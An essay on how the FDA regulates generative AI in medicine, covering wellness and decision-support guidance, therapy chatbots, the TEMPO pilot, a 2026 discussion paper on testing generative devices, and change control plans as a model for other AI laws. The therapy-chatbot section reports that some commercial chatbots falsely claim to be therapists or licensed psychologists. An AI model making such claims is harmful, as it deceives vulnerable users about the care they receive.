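The same patient could ask a general assistant how much insulin to take, and may get an answer that no doctor planned and no regulator reviewed. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. The FDA therefore regulates a company that builds a careful insulin app, but not one whose general-purpose chatbot also answers questions about insulin.

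This makes some sense, since a medical encyclopedia isn't a device and the FDA could hardly review every product that contains health information. But the comparison gets weaker as an assistant's answers become more personal, because an encyclopedia doesn't take a patient's readings and reply with a number.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued two guidance documents that somewhat widened the range of unregulated products. One concerns wellness products, which the law excludes from regulation if they encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA now accepts that a wristband estimating blood pressure can be a wellness product, as long as its maker doesn't offer the reading for managing a medical condition. Some generative features avoided review before this change. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added AI-written wellness advice to its over-the-counter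 product in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

The other document covers decision support for health professionals. Software can fall outside the device definition if it supports a doctor's judgement without replacing it, and if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA previously treated software that offered only one recommendation as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that, according to Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the agency reversed its 2022 position on two radiology uses.

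The condition about independent review is hard for language models to meet. A doctor can check a recommendation against a cited guideline, but a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer, and a busy doctor may not check at all. Patients are even less able to check, and the exclusion for decision support does not cover software meant for them.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after the guidance came out. In *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (2026) thought that professional use could bring the company under FDA regulation. But as long as OpenAI claims no diagnostic purpose, the agency would have to rely on how people use the product, which is a much weaker basis for regulation than an advertisement. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing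 around the FDA-regulated space".

### Therapy chatbots

A chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, but a companion chatbot sold without any health claim generally isn't, even if a lonely person uses both in the same way.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. Experts worried about people relying on unregulated chatbots. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used one for their mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

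Those false claims are hard to judge under a test based on the maker's intentions. A company may advertise only friendly conversation on its website while its chatbot introduces itself as a licensed psychologist. The FDA could argue that a company that knows about this and lets it continue intends the product for therapy. This argument is reasonable, but weaker if the chatbot makes the claim only after a user asks it to play a psychologist.

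Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not their makers claim a medical use. This would close the gap, but light duties like California's seem a better fit than full device rules for products sold without medical claims.

The FDA is letting some patients use an AI therapist before it has authorised one. Under a pilot called TEMPO, it does not intend to enforce premarket authorisation requirements for selected digital devices when their makers offer them through a Medicare programme for chronic disease. One of the first four participants is Limbic, whose voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Another, SonderMind,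 has an app for use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive lists several groups who should not use the app, including people who are suicidal or psychotic.

The pilot could produce evidence on real patients, which annual reviews of news reports can't provide. Medicare's payments reward better outcomes, so companies have a reason to measure them. But the patients are trying products whose safety the FDA has not established through its normal review, and patients with significant depression can become suicidal during treatment. The pilot's value will depend on how quickly the FDA notices harm and stops the product causing it.

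### Testing a device that can say anything

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency asks for ideas in the paper, which changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new powers from Congress.

The basic difficulty is the number of possible conversations. A maker can test a feeding-tube tool on a representative set of X-rays. For generative devices, the FDA writes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

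The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. First, the maker would test the device's medical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety on benchmarks. The maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, perhaps by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect care. For some devices, the agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

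The comparison with doctors is useful but imperfect. A medical exam helps predict how well a doctor will practice partly because a person who passes it probably has many related abilities. A language model may pass the same exam and then fail on a question any nurse could answer, so monitoring after sale matters more. However, MedTech Dive quotes the medical ethicist Kellie Owens as saying that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

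The paper bases risk on how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A score for someone's long-term risk of heart disease is at the mild end, while telling a patient to go to hospital now is much more directive. A chatbot may move from one to the other within a conversation, so its risk may rise after the FDA has classified it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part test but firmly opposes applying it to software outside the legal definition of a device, which would leave the regulatory status of general chatbots unchanged.

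Change control plans are harder to write for these products, too. Many device makers build on another company's model, and that company may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device maker can't describe these updates in its plan if it doesn't know about them. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information for device makers to refer to in their applications. This would help reviewers, but the information is of limited use once the developer has replaced the model. The device maker would still need to keep the old version available or retest its product before switching.

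According to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the agency received hundreds of comments by the October deadline. It had apparently not proposed a policy by early December.

### Could other AI laws copy the plan?

Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, hopes that the agency's approach to generative AI will become a "potential model for regulators around the world" (FDA, 2026). So far, the change control plan is a better candidate, because it already has a legal basis and a record of use. Its main attraction is that the maker commits to a test before knowing the results, so it can't lower the pass mark if a retrained model performs poorly. The regulator also doesn't have to review every update.

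The usual reply is that this works only where a product has a fixed purpose and someone can measure its performance. The X-ray tool meets both conditions, because it has one purpose and doctors can find out where the tube was. Software for ranking job applicants meets only the first. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done, so no test set can contain all the right answers.

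A plan for hiring software could still cover measurable results. The maker might promise that each new version will give the same score when only the applicant's name changes, and that it won't reject qualified older applicants more often than the previous version did. Those tests would miss some unfairness, but they would be better than a notice that the software has changed, which is roughly what Colorado will require. The reply is therefore right about general assistants but too pessimistic about many products on the EU's high-risk list.

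A more serious obstacle is that under most AI laws, nobody approves the plan. The FDA reviews it along with the device, but the maker of hiring software in the EU normally assesses its own product. The AI Act's exception for changes planned in the original assessment would let that company write and approve its own plan, so it could set targets that it was certain to meet. Lawmakers could require an outside assessor to check the targets, at some cost to small firms.

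Even a conscientious assessor would have little to approve for a general assistant, because its maker can't list the specific changes a new model will bring, let alone test each one in thousands of uses. One partial solution, which UpDoc uses, is to keep the important decision in a small, fixed component and use the language model for conversation. A recruitment company could do the same by letting a model answer applicants' questions while a fixed formula ranks them. But the company would lose much of what makes the model useful, such as its ability to recognise a good applicant with an unusual CV.
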